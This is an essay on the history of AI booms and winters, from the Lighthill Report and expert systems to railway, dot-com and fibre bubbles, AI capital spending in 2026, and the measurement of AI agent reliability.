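Britain's Science Research Council was receiving more and more applications to fund AI research, so it asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician at Cambridge, for an outsider's view. He spent two months reading and corresponding with researchers. The council published his survey together with their replies as the *Lighthill Report*, by Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues (1973). Unlike ALPAC, Lighthill had no test results or costs of his own to report.

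Lighthill divided AI into three parts. Category A was advanced automation, such as reading printed characters, and category C was the use of computers to model the brain and nervous system. Category B, "building robots", lay between them and covered general programs and machines that imitate human abilities without doing a useful job. He thought A and C had achieved respectable results, though far less than people had promised. B had disappointed almost everyone, and without it he saw no reason to treat AI as one field.

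His main technical argument was about the "combinatorial explosion". If a program must choose among ten actions at each step, there are 100,000 possible plans of five steps and 10 billion of ten steps. A computer a thousand times as fast can search only three steps further. Programs therefore need knowledge of the subject to narrow the search, and in 1973 people had to supply that knowledge by hand.

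The best counterexample at the time was SHRDLU, a program by Terry Winograd of MIT that could discuss imaginary blocks on a table in ordinary English and move them around. Lighthill admired it but doubted the method would work in a larger world. Winograd later agreed, saying he had carefully scripted the famous dialogue and that the program had never worked robustly even with blocks.

The psychologist Stuart Sutherland replied that category B was basic research with its own clear aim, to find the general principles behind intelligent behaviour. John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", objected in his *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”* that Lighthill referred to many authors but no specific papers. Haigh says that the council commissioned the report to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh. Lighthill described the report as a "highly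 personal view" to help council members, and gave no costed recommendations.

His forecasts for the following 25 years were fairly good. He agreed that nobody should expect a general system able to learn and handle a large body of knowledge before 2000, while some colleagues predicted one for the 1980s. He also expected AI to split into specialities tied to particular applications, which largely happened in the 1990s. Language models have since undone much of that split, since one company can sell them for translation, programming and tutoring. But he called handwriting recognition "completely out of reach", and by the 1990s banks were using computers to read handwritten cheques.

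British universities and funders lost confidence in AI for almost a decade. Confidence returned after 1982, when the government included AI in the Alvey Programme, a large computing programme.

### Who had a winter in the 1970s?

In the United States, the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) reportedly spent more on AI in the 1960s than the rest of the world combined. Most of the money went to MIT and Stanford, without competitive review or any commitment to deliver something specific. In 1973 Congress barred the agency from funding research with no direct military use, because many people during the Vietnam War thought the armed forces had too much influence over universities. ARPA became DARPA, with a D for "Defense", and its grants came with more conditions.

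The law covered all of ARPA's research, so AI research could have lost funding that year even if researchers had delivered everything they promised. The law also makes Lighthill's influence abroad hard to establish, since American budgets would probably have changed without him.

Haigh looked for signs of a general decline and found growth. Membership of SIGART, the AI group within the main American computing society, rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978. He suspects the story of a first winter comes from the few famous laboratories that had relied on ARPA, whose researchers later wrote the memoirs and gave the keynote speeches.

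Joining a society costs little, so the membership figures are a better measure of interest in AI than of funding. They are still hard to reconcile with a collapse of confidence. By the definition used here, Britain had an AI winter in the 1970s, and American machine translation had one from the late 1960s. For American AI as a whole, the evidence suggests that budgets tightened at a few leading laboratories while the field grew.

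### Expert systems

The next boom came from expert systems, programs that stored a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules. A knowledge engineer interviewed the specialist, wrote the rules and loaded them into a program that could chain them together. When the system got a case wrong, the engineer traced the chain back to the faulty rule and asked the specialist for a better one. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, who led this work, claimed that a few hundred good rules could match a professional.

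The best-known success was XCON, which worked out the parts needed for each computer that the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) sold. Its first version had 480 rules. DEC said that XCON and a related system saved more than $40 million a year, according to Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM, 2024). Start-ups sold software for building such systems, and Senator's *Implications for AI Research* (2026) cites estimates of about $1 billion invested in 1985.

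Governments joined in because they feared Japan. In 1982 the Japanese government began the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build computers that would reason with logic and understand ordinary language. Feigenbaum warned that Japan would overtake the United States in computing as it had in televisions and motorcycles, and called for "a kind of space shuttle program" for knowledge systems. DARPA started its Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983, and Britain and the European Community funded their own programmes.

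At the American AI association's 1984 conference in Austin, Drew McDermott of Yale opened a panel by describing "deep unease" among experienced researchers that excessive expectations would end in disaster (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985, *The Dark Ages of AI*). In his worst case for the next five years, DARPA's autonomous vehicles would fail, the Fifth Generation would go nowhere, every start-up would close, large companies would lose interest, and researchers would rename their projects to get money. He said some people called this the "AI Winter", after the nuclear winter that scientists feared would follow a nuclear war.

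Haigh writes that events then took place "just as described", which slightly overstates how closely they matched McDermott's scenario. DARPA did give up its autonomous vehicle at the end of 1987 and shifted its computing money to numerical supercomputers, and the Fifth Generation project ended in 1992 with little commercial effect. But several of the start-ups survived for years, including Carnegie Group, which another company bought in 1998, and the original Teknowledge, which closed in the late 2000s. McDermott had also called his scenario unlikely, so he deserves more credit for seeing the risk than for forecasting the result.

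### Why the boom ended

Expert systems were brittle, giving unreliable answers to cases just outside their rules. They also could not learn, so people had to keep editing the rules as the world changed. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its systems. Most companies could not afford that, especially as a shortage of AI specialists had driven up wages. Senator adds that the systems often automated only a small part of a job. Diagnosis, for instance, takes up little of a doctor's day, so automating it would not have saved much time.

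Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which store information in linked tables. Both started as bold ideas that many people doubted, grew out of prototypes in universities and company laboratories, and reached customers through start-ups. But nearly every large company came to use relational databases, and Oracle, which sold them, became one of the most successful businesses in the world. Haigh attributes the difference to customers' struggle to acquire the skills that expert systems required.

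AI hardware was a separate problem. AI programmers mostly used the language Lisp, and companies such as Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc. sold expensive workstations designed to run it fast. These machines could not keep up with the general-purpose workstations that Sun and Apollo sold to far more customers, and the market for them collapsed in 1987. A company could stop buying Lisp machines without giving up on AI, because it could run the same programs on a cheaper computer.

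Confidence fell too. *Artificial Intelligence*, a 1994 article in the programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's, described how the phrase "artificial intelligence" had once "worked magic" with investors but had then become a liability, so firms hid the AI in their products. References to AI in English-language books fell through the 1990s and by 2010 were below a third of their peak. But the winter was not worldwide. In South Korea, AI funding and publications rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

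### Hendler's three conditions

The computer scientist James Hendler thought that no single failure caused the winter of the 1980s. In Hendler (2008), *Avoiding Another AI Winter*, he argued that three things came together, which Wilson (2025), in *NLP Meets the World*, summarises:

- The US government cut funding for AI in the 1970s. The effect took five to ten years to appear, because projects with approved grants could finish.
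- AI researchers "disowned" expert systems, which were working in industry, in favour of problems where they had made less progress. The field then got little credit for its successes.
- Computers able to run AI became much cheaper and easier to own, which upset the existing balance of power in research.

The third condition fits the fate of the Lisp machines well. The second is also plausible and explains the title of Phillips's (1999) MIT thesis on AI start-ups of the 1980s, *If It Works, It's Not AI*. For example, database companies added rule processing to their products, and customers came to think of it as a database feature.

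The first is the weakest. If the main cuts came in 1973 and 1974, a delay of five to ten years puts their effect between 1978 and 1984. Government money was returning by the end of that period, and DARPA's new programme was a year old when McDermott gave his warning. The cuts may still have done harm by reducing the number of researchers trained in the 1970s, which would help explain the shortage of specialists in the 1980s.

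Wilson finds it hard to say whether these conditions hold today, because judging them is partly subjective. The second condition seems mostly absent, since companies now apply the label "AI" to as many products as they can.

### Software agents and the semantic web

Enthusiasm for software agents, programs that act on a user's behalf, also rose and fell in the late 1990s, a period people usually remember as an AI winter. In a widely read 1996 survey, Hyacinth Nwana warned that organisations that did not invest in agents might be committing "commercial hara-kiri". In a 1999 article, Nwana admitted that expectations had been too high. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen remark that perhaps the companies that did invest were the ones that harmed themselves.

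In 2001 Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web, and two colleagues proposed a new use for agents. In their "semantic web", pages would carry statements that computers could interpret, so that an agent could find a suitable clinic and book an appointment. A research boom followed but had faded by about 2010. Website owners had to add the statements themselves, for agents that hardly anyone used yet.

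The number of swings in AI's history depends on what people choose to call AI. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen collected sixteen published charts of that history and converted them to one scale, from +10 for the hottest summer to −10 for the coldest winter. The charts typically showed 1995 to 2010 as a winter, and none included agents or the semantic web. The standard classification of computer science doesn't put the semantic web under AI either, although the semantic web's founders wanted machines to reason. Counting it as AI adds a boom and a disappointment.

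### Speech recognition

Promises about speech recognition failed for longer. In the early 1970s, Lighthill wrote that the large sums spent on recognising ordinary speech were "wholly wasted". Roberto Pieraccini, who worked on speech technology for decades, recalls in *The AI Illusion* (2026) that in the 1990s he and many colleagues thought natural conversation with machines was a few years away. They repeated this every year for decades. In 2005 a critic collected Bill Gates's predictions since 1997 and found six different years by which speech recognition would become mainstream: 2007, 2002, 2008, 2003, 2010 and 2015.

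Companies raised money and launched products based on these expectations. Meeting them took nearly thirty more years and, in Pieraccini's words, "a completely different technology". This is one engineer's recollection, but he took part in the failure and has no obvious reason to exaggerate it.

Natural conversation with computers was still more than twenty years away in 1997, so a sceptic who said then that it was not close would have been right, but one who said it would never come would have been wrong. An investor who believed in the goal would also have been wrong to back the methods of the time. Machine translation followed a similar course, because the systems that eventually worked learned from enormous amounts of text instead of following hand-written grammar.

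### Is another winter due?

Past AI winters are weak evidence that the present boom must end in a bust, because there have been so few of them. Many people draw that conclusion from the historical pattern, which Garvey describes in Technology's Stories: "the booms have always been followed by busts".

Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for small samples, gives a rough idea of how much. If *s* out of *n* past booms ended in a winter, the estimated chance that the next one will is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2), assuming that every underlying rate was equally likely before any booms were observed. On the usual account, two out of two booms ended in a winter, which gives 75%. If Haigh is right that only the second did, the result is 50%, the same as with no history at all. Neither figure indicates when a winter would come, and both assume that the booms of the 1960s, the 1980s and today all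 had the same chance of ending in one.

The argument also assumes that the collapses had a common cause, usually that AI could not do what its promoters had promised. That was true of machine translation and expert systems, and it is the strongest part of the case. Technical failure made AI vulnerable, but circumstances outside the field also helped determine when funding ended. ALPAC found that nobody needed more translation, Congress had the Vietnam War in mind, and Sun sold a cheaper workstation.

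Calling a winter "due" also assumes that one becomes more likely as time passes. This could be true if expectations rise faster than performance every year, but then the warning sign is the gap between them, not the date. McDermott, for example, pointed to particular promises, such as the autonomous vehicles, that he thought might fail.

Senator describes two ways a boom can end without a winter. Expectations may slowly decline to a realistic level, which is the outcome he hopes for, or the technology may succeed so completely that it transforms the world, as the internet eventually did. He does not rule out the second outcome for language models.

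Another AI winter would not settle whether AI will become transformative. The winter that began in the late 1980s lasted six years by the usual account and two decades by Haigh's. A delay of either length would make forecasts of AGI by 2030 badly wrong, but machine translation and speech recognition both succeeded after long periods of discouragement.

### What has changed since the earlier booms

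AI's funders, and what they get for their money, have changed a great deal. The investment figures in the table and the share of organisations using AI come from Senator.

| | 1960s and early 1970s | 1980s | Mid-2020s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Mainly US military agencies | Companies (about $1 billion in 1985) and governments | Mainly companies (over $252 billion in 2024) |
| Revenue from AI | Almost none | Software tools, consulting and workstations | Large and growing fast |
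| Users | Researchers and a few government offices | Specialists in large companies | The general public, and 78% of organisations |
| Dependence on a few state funders | Very high | Considerable | Low |

Most of these differences make a winter like the earlier ones less likely. No single committee could now do to AI what ALPAC did to machine translation, because AI's customers do not need government grants to pay for it. Revenue gives companies a reason to continue even if the larger promises fail. People who use a chatbot every day can judge its usefulness directly, whereas the officials who paid for machine translation had to rely on demonstrations and expert reports. The chips that run AI come from some of the world's richest companies rather than from small firms like Symbolics.

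Other differences favour the sceptics. Spending on AI is now so large that it depends on investors expecting much more revenue than AI earns today, and public agencies could not replace those investors if they left. A few companies account for much of the spending, so the field now depends on their boards and the markets that finance them, where it once depended on a few state funders. A fall in share prices would hardly have affected Minsky's laboratory in 1965, but it could now lead to a research winter within a year or two. Cheaper competitors could also displace today's most expensive models, as Sun's workstations displaced the Lisp machine. As in 1987, that would hurt particular companies much more than the people using the technology.

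After inflation, $252 billion is more than eighty times the estimate for 1985, although the two figures probably do not count quite the same things. A 90% fall in investment would be a winter, but AI would still receive about eight times as much as at the height of the expert systems boom. That money would buy less progress at the frontier than the comparison suggests, because training a leading model now costs far more than writing the few thousand rules of an expert system did.

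## Investment bubbles in railways, the internet and AI

A fall in share prices could now cut off money for AI research, as government committees once did. It therefore matters whether the present boom is a bubble, with prices or spending that later returns will not justify. Suppose investors pay £100 to build a railway whose profits turn out to be worth £40, while passengers gain £200 from faster and cheaper travel. The investors lost £60 in a bubble, even though the railway benefited the country. Likewise, people who call AI a bubble are making a claim about investors' returns, and they could be right even if AI works well.

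Investors usually keep little of what an innovation is worth. *Are bubbles good, actually?* (Harford, 2025) cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that innovating American companies kept 3.7% of the value of their new ideas between 1948 and 2001, with most of the rest going to consumers. If AI's benefits divide in a similar way, AI could be a terrible investment even if it is very good for society.

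### What economists mean by a bubble

*The Bubble Triangle* (Quinn and Turner, 2020) defines a bubble as a steep rise in an asset's price followed by a steep fall, a definition borrowed from the economic historian Charles Kindleberger. Anyone can check a price chart for this pattern, but only after the fall. Other economists also require the price to depart from the asset's fundamental value, which is the future income it will bring, discounted because money received later is worth less. This is closer to what people usually mean by a bubble, but a high enough forecast of income can justify any price. Eugene Fama, a leading theorist of efficient markets, thinks the word has no meaning and complains that it "drives me nuts".

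Bubbles are less common than their reputation suggests. Marginal Revolution's *How frequent are price bubbles?* (2026) quotes a study by Goetzmann, Manninen and Tyler of American shares from 1792 to 2024, which found that bubbles, defined as large booms whose gains were reversed by a crash, were extremely rare. Booms did not reliably predict crashes, but they did predict larger price swings in both directions.

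### The railway mania of the 1840s

British investors in the 1840s had some reason to trust railways. A mania in the 1830s had looked foolish after a crash in 1837, but the lines opened and the industry's revenue grew about tenfold. In *This time is different* (Odlyzko, 2010), Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician who studies technology manias, describes the 1830s episode as both wildly speculative and profitable. He thinks its success misled the investors of the 1840s.

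Between 1844 and 1848 Parliament approved nearly 9,800 miles of new railway line, when the existing network was about 2,000 miles. Individuals, including Charles Darwin and the Brontë sisters, supplied almost all the money. Odlyzko (2010) reports in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* that they spent about £44 million in 1847, the peak year, when the government's whole budget was about £50 million. Odlyzko puts total spending in the mania at the equivalent of $4 to $5 trillion for the modern United States, relative to the size of the economy.

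An index of railway shares fell 64%, from 167.9 in July 1845 to 60.5 in October 1849. Many people blamed George Hudson, the "Railway King", who had falsified accounts and stolen from his shareholders. Odlyzko (2012), in *The Railway Mania*, argues that fraud only hid the losses for a while. The new lines cost about 50% more than projected, brought in 30 to 40% less revenue, and spent about half of that revenue on running costs instead of the expected 40%. The table applies these errors to a line that its promoters expected to cost £100 and earn 7% a year, a typical projection.

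| | Projected | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of construction | £100 | £150 |
| Yearly revenue | £11.70 | £7.60 |
| Yearly running costs | £4.70 | £3.80 |
| Yearly profit | £7.00 | £3.80 |
| Return on the money invested | 7% | 2.5% |

Each error was moderate, but together they cut the return by almost two thirds, to less than the 3% that British government debt paid in 1844.

Odlyzko thinks railway investors could have known that revenue would fall short of what they expected. Railways took in £6 million in 1845, and he infers from the network investors had in mind that they were counting on about £60 million a year by 1850 or 1852. That would have been over a tenth of the economy and as much as the country paid in taxes. Actual revenue in 1852 was £15 million. He compares the investors to someone with a 50,000-seat ballpark whose business plan needs a crowd of at least 150,000. Hardly anyone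 did the calculation, because they were busy with the problems of building the railways.

Campbell (2010), in *Cross-Section of a ‘Bubble’*, disputes that investors were irrational. He compared railways with banks, canals and other companies in each of 417 weeks from 1843 to 1850. After he allowed for dividends, risk and later dividend growth, railway shares were no more expensive than the others in any week. This is a serious objection to the claim of irrationality, but it does not show that the investment was sound, because Campbell studied only established railways that could pay dividends, not the new lines on which investors wasted so much. His measure of growth also uses dividends that investors could not yet have seen. Without that measure, railway shares looked overpriced for between 31 and 110 weeks.

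The lines that companies had built stayed in use. The Economist wrote in 1855 that railways were an honour to the age mechanically, but "commercially, they are great failures". By the early 1920s the network had about 24,000 miles in service, roughly what enthusiasts in 1845 had expected by 1851, so their forecast came true about seventy years late.

### The dot-com and fibre busts

On 10 March 2000 the Nasdaq, an American share index with many technology companies, peaked at 5,132. By September 2002 it had fallen 77%, wiping out $4.4 trillion, and after inflation it did not recover until January 2018. *Bubbles and Crashes*, by Goldfarb and Kirsch, gives these figures and opens with the example of the toy shop eToys. In February 2000 investors valued eToys at $7.7 billion, a third more than Toys "R" Us, although its annual revenue only matched what Toys "R" Us took in a day. eToys closed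 in March 2001.

Fewer dot-com companies failed than people remember. According to strategy+business, 48% of a random sample of companies that sought venture capital in 1999 survived for five years, though a company can survive without ever repaying its investors.

Telecommunications companies made the larger physical investment. Fortune (2025) reports that they laid more than 80 million miles of optical fibre across the United States, encouraged by a claim from the telephone company WorldCom that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. Traffic was actually doubling about once a year. At the claimed rate, it would grow about 25,000-fold in four years, compared with about 16-fold at the actual rate.

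Companies then applied the internet's supposed growth rate to the whole network. In *What caused the telecom crash*, Odlyzko shows that the internet used only 10% of long-distance bandwidth at the end of 1997. Private data lines used 45% and were growing by 40% a year, and telephone calls used the other 45% and were growing by 10%. At those rates, total demand would grow about fourfold in four years, which is roughly what happened. Meanwhile, capacity grew about 500-fold. Companies laid five times as much fibre, and engineers made the glut much worse by finding ways to send a hundred times as much data through each strand.

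The long-distance fibre cost about $100 billion, but the losses spread through the whole industry. In October 2002 the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, Michael Powell, counted nearly 500,000 lost jobs, $2 trillion of lost market value and more than 60 bankruptcies (Powell (2002), in *Remarks of Michael K. Powell*). He admitted that the government had encouraged the new companies by signalling that it would not let them fail. Couper, Hejkal and Wolman (2003), in *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications*, also attribute much of the boom and bust to regulation, along with technical change that made forecasts very uncertain. Total revenue from telephone and data services kept rising throughout the crash, which hit the companies that had sold the equipment.

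Nobody knows exactly how much of the fibre came into use. Fortune reports that 85 to 95% was still dark, or unused, four years after the bust. In Lightwave's *Is too much fiber not enough?*, a fibre manufacturer objected to similar figures, arguing that averages hide busy periods, though it had an interest in selling more fibre. About a decade later much of the old capacity was still unlit, yet companies installed 19 million miles of new fibre in 2011, according to Communications of the ACM's *Dark Fiber Is Lighting Up*. In *The rise and fall of the 90's telecom bubble*, a 2023 thread on a mailing list for network engineers, Odlyzko said his impression was that better fibre had come on the market and companies had pulled it through empty conduits left over from the boom. He had no data on this and asked the engineers for some.

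The railway and internet bubbles are a poor precedent for anyone who hopes that surplus AI chips will become useful later. A conduit or a railway embankment lasts decades, whereas a chip bought in 2026 will probably be obsolete by the early 2030s.

### Are bubbles good for society?

Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, distinguishes bad financial bubbles from industrial ones, which leave something useful behind. Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, told the columnist Thornhill in *AI's double bubble trouble*, "Bubbles are great. May the bubbles continue." Thornhill thinks AI is probably both kinds of bubble at once.

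A reasonable theory supports this optimism. If competitors quickly copy every good idea, sober investors may refuse to fund any of them, but during a mania those ideas get developed anyway. Quinn and Turner add that bubbles encourage people to start companies, whose technology can help later inventors.

The economist Carlota Perez gives the best-known historical account of this kind in *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002). She describes five technological revolutions since the 1770s, each lasting around half a century. In the first half, the "installation period", financiers invest heavily in the new technology and its infrastructure until speculation ends in a crash. Governments and companies then adjust their rules and habits. In the "deployment period" that follows, established producers replace financiers as the leading investors, and the technology spreads through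 the rest of the economy. The railway mania and the dot-com crash both come at the end of an installation period.

Perez's account explains why a technology can survive a crash, but it has only five cases, and she chose them because they were revolutions. It also fits AI awkwardly. Perez wrote in 2024 that AI was a development within the computer revolution, not a new revolution. On that reading, that revolution's installation period ended with the dot-com crash, and the present boom is out of sequence.

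Survivorship bias makes investment bubbles look better than they are, as it does the hype cycle, because a craze for a technology that came to nothing leaves no infrastructure and few historians study it. For example, speeches about the benefits of speculation rarely mention the British promoters of the 1830s who proposed sail-powered trains and rocket-powered locomotives.

Even successful technologies might have done better without a bubble. Quinn told Harford that Britain still suffers from the inefficient railway network that competing speculators laid out, while much of Europe planned its lines centrally. Since other countries got railways too, the fact that Britain got them is not enough to justify the mania. But the mania was not necessarily harmful overall, because it is hard to know how long Britain would have waited for a planned network.

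### Which innovations had bubbles

Goldfarb and Kirsch tried to avoid one kind of selection bias by including technologies that had no bubble. They compare the usual method to studying the diets of winning racehorses without asking what the losers ate. They searched share prices, newspapers and industry histories for signs of speculation in 58 major innovations from 1850 to 1970. Among the innovations they describe in detail, they found clear booms and busts in radio, weaker ones in television and the telephone, and none in insulin, polyester or the laser.

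They identify four things that make a bubble more likely:

- Nobody knows which companies will make money from the innovation, or how.
- Investors can buy shares in "pure plays", companies whose fortunes depend mainly on it.
- A convincing story persuades many people to expect the same future.
- Inexperienced investors can easily join in.

Electric arc lighting shows how much can depend on the market alone, since the same lamps led to a bubble in London but not in Cleveland. Charles Brush lit a square in Cleveland in 1879 to great amazement, but a few rich local people financed his company and its shares hardly traded. In London, small investors could buy lighting shares and pay for them two weeks later. Electrical companies registered there with £9 million of authorised capital in the first five months of 1882, and then share prices collapsed. Goldfarb and Kirsch blame the bubble, and the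 law that followed it, for keeping London dark into the 1890s.

The study has two weaknesses. Goldfarb and Kirsch call a boom and bust a "bubble" only if it came with new investors and a popular story, so their finding that bubbles involve new investors and stories is partly true by definition. Their evidence about booms and busts in general avoids this problem, and they also tested the finished theory on thirty more recent technologies. The second weakness is that they took their sample from a list of major innovations, so they can say which important technologies attract bubbles, but not how many bubbles form around technologies that never become important.

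AI seems to meet all four of Goldfarb and Kirsch's conditions for a bubble. Companies disagree about whether the money will go to chips, models or applications, and Nvidia is close to a pure play. AGI is a very powerful story, and anybody who has used a chatbot may feel qualified to invest. But Goldfarb and Kirsch found that some technologies met the conditions without having a bubble, so meeting them is a reason for caution but far from proof that AI is in one.

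### AI's spending, revenue and share prices in 2026

Four companies do much of the spending. The plans in the table come from Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (October 2026). Where a company gave a range, the table shows the highest figure.

| Company | Planned capital spending, 2026 | How it can earn the money back |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | Renting out computers, online shopping |
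| Alphabet (Google) | $205 billion | Advertising, renting out computers, its own AI products |
| Microsoft | $170 billion | Renting out computers, office software |
| Meta | $145 billion | Mainly advertising |
| Total | $740 billion | |

The same four spent about $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware (2026), though this includes spending unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. By late October 2026, the four and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion in future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (The Next Web, October 2026). That total includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI. It probably overlaps with the yearly plans, so the two figures should not be added together. The boom has pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they spend more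 than their businesses bring in.

Benjamin Todd calculated in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined annualised revenue of $100 billion by July. Annualised revenue is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, so a fast-growing company will have collected less than that over the previous twelve months. Forecasters with strong records had expected the two companies to reach $90 billion by the end of the year. In November 2025 Odlyzko had told Harford that railway investors at least understood what railways were supposed to do, and that with generative AI "we are losing contact with reality". Revenue on this scale is fairly good evidence against the suggestion that nobody knows what AI is for, but it does not address his arithmetic about railways.

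Share prices still fell. On 5 November the Nasdaq dropped 5.5% to 24,315, about 12% below its October record (The Next Web, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...*, November 2026). Chip stocks did worse, and their index lost a quarter of its value over October and November (24/7 Wall St., December 2026). The Nasdaq fell again on 4 December, to 24,187 (Xinhua, December 2026). Reuters (November 2026) attributed the November drop to worries about financing and about returns on AI spending, and to the possibility that the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow the construction of data centres.

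Commentators had been announcing the end of the bubble for months. In March, seven months before the Nasdaq's record, John Higgins of Capital Economics said that the AI share bubble had already burst (Rogelberg, 2026). He also worried that the earnings might not last. Nvidia's revenue had just risen by 73% in a year, which makes a high share price look reasonable, but that revenue comes mostly from other companies' capital spending. If those companies stop building, Nvidia's earnings and share price fall together, as happened to the makers of telecommunications equipment.

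The strategist Dhaval Joshi sees successive bubbles rather than one large one, as investors repeatedly misjudge which companies will capture AI's value and then correct themselves (Fortune, 2026). This fits the uncertainty that Goldfarb and Kirsch describe, but a theory in which some bubble is always bursting would be hard to prove wrong.

### What one year's spending has to earn

Accountants spread the cost of equipment over the years it lasts. If everything the four companies buy in 2026 lasted five years, $740 billion would add $148 billion a year to their costs. They would need more revenue than that to break even, because electricity, staff and other running costs take part of it:

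revenue needed = spending ÷ lifetime ÷ margin

The margin here is the share of revenue left after subtracting running costs but not equipment costs. The table gives the extra yearly revenue needed to break even on the 2026 spending alone.

| Lifetime | Yearly cost | 30% margin | 50% margin | 70% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $247 billion | $822 billion | $493 billion | $352 billion |
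| 5 years | $148 billion | $493 billion | $296 billion | $211 billion |
| 8 years | $93 billion | $308 billion | $185 billion | $132 billion |

The largest estimate is more than six times the smallest, and nobody outside the companies knows which assumptions are right. For instance, if 60% of the money was spent on chips that last four years and the rest on buildings and power supplies that last twenty, the yearly cost would be $126 billion. If only three quarters of the spending were for AI, the five-year figure of $148 billion would fall to $111 billion.

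Investors also want a profit. A return of 10% a year raises the five-year cost from $148 billion to about $195 billion, which raises the revenue needed at a 50% margin from $296 billion to about $390 billion.

The $100 billion of AI revenue can't be compared directly with these figures, because it belongs to OpenAI and Anthropic, while the costs belong to four other companies, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing power from large cloud companies. If customers paid them $100 billion and they spent $60 billion of it on rent, the cloud companies would have $60 billion towards their costs. Adding the two amounts together would count the $60 billion twice. The $100 billion also leaves out whatever the four earn from AI directly, such as Meta's gains from better-targeted advertising, which are hard to separate from the rest of its income.

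Each year's spending also adds to the costs carried over from earlier years. If the four companies spent $740 billion every year on equipment that lasts five years, their yearly cost would reach $740 billion by the fifth year. At a 50% margin, they would need about $1.5 trillion in yearly revenue. That is nearly 5% of a US economy of roughly $32 trillion, though the companies sell worldwide.

Odlyzko's ballpark test is less decisive for AI than it was for railways. The amount of coal and the number of passengers to carry limited railway revenue in 1845, whereas the possible revenue from AI depends on what AI will be able to do. If it could take over a large part of paid work, $1.5 trillion would be a modest sum, but a better office assistant would be unlikely to bring in that much. Spending on this scale for several years therefore makes sense mainly to people who expect something close to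 transformative AI, or who think they can stop spending in time.

### What falling shares and better models do not prove

Share prices can fall even if AI was not overhyped, although many people will conclude from the fall in autumn 2026 that it was. Prices can also fall because borrowing has become more expensive, because an election changed the outlook for construction, or because a competitor will get the profits. Delay alone can lower a share price. At a discount rate of 10%, a payment of $100 due in five years is worth $62 today, and the same payment due in ten years is worth $39. An investor who learns that success will take five years longer should therefore pay 38% less for the shares, even if success is still certain.

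A share in the Radio Corporation of America fell from $568 in September 1929 to $15 in 1932 (Goldfarb and Kirsch), but radio went on to reach almost every American home. On the day the Nasdaq fell by 5.5% in November 2026, METR published its estimate that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate. In both cases, falling prices were poor evidence about the technology. Falling prices can be evidence of hype if they follow news that the products do not work, but the news is better evidence than the prices in that case.

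AI's astonishing progress does not rule out a bubble, because railways and optical fibre also made astonishing progress during theirs. Progress in fibre even helped to ruin investors, because each improvement multiplied capacity that nobody was using. Better AI could similarly hurt today's investors if new chips make the old ones worthless within three years, or if competitors copy each advance so fast that prices fall to cost. Harford calls this the "alchemist's fallacy", because gold is no longer worth much once everyone knows how to make it from lead.

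Technical progress is some evidence against a bubble, since a technology that fails will rarely repay its investors. But ruling out a bubble also requires knowing what customers will pay, which companies will get the money, and whether it will arrive before the equipment wears out.

Railway investors would have learned more from revenue per mile than from the share index. Revenue per mile fell from £3,470 in 1845 to £2,100 in 1849, while the network more than doubled. The nearest equivalent for AI is revenue per dollar of equipment in service. If that kept falling while companies kept building, it would be a stronger warning than a one-month fall in the Nasdaq.

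## Reliability: why a system that can do a task may still not be usable

Whether AI earns back what companies spend on it depends partly on how often it makes mistakes. A system is capable of a task if it can do it at least some of the time under favourable conditions. It is reliable if it keeps succeeding when people repeat the task, vary it slightly or try it in the real world. Most benchmarks instead report the share of answers a model gets right on one try, and systems with the same score can be good for quite different things.

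For example, three systems might each get half of their answers right on a single try. The table shows what happens if they attempt every task four times.

| System | Right on one try | Right at least once in four | Right all four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task is a coin toss | 50% | 94% | 6% |
| A third of tasks always succeed, a third always fail, a third are coin tosses | 50% | 65% | 35% |
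| Half of tasks always succeed, half always fail | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Researchers call the chance of at least one success in four tries pass@4, and the chance that all four tries succeed pass^4. A mathematician with proof-checking software would want the coin-tossing system, since one correct proof is enough. An airline that lets a chatbot issue refunds would want the system that never varies, because it could learn which requests the chatbot can handle and pass the others to staff.

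### Measuring reliability separately

American aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrowed ideas from aviation and nuclear engineering to divide the reliability of an AI agent into four parts:

- Consistency: does the agent get the same result, by similar steps and at a similar cost, when it repeats a task?
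- Robustness: does it still work if a tool fails, a database changes its format or a user rephrases the request?
- Predictability: is it right when it is confident, and less confident when it is wrong?
- Safety: how often does it break the rules, and how much harm does it do when it does?

The researchers tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 general office-style tasks and 26 airline customer-service tasks. They ran each agent on every task five times, and also reworded the instructions and made tools fail on purpose. The newer models were much more accurate, but their overall reliability had improved only slightly, and on the general tasks hardly at all. Most agents handled broken tools well, but many did worse when a request was reworded. The newer models' stated confidence was closer to their average success rate, but on the general tasks they were no better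 at telling which of their own answers were wrong.

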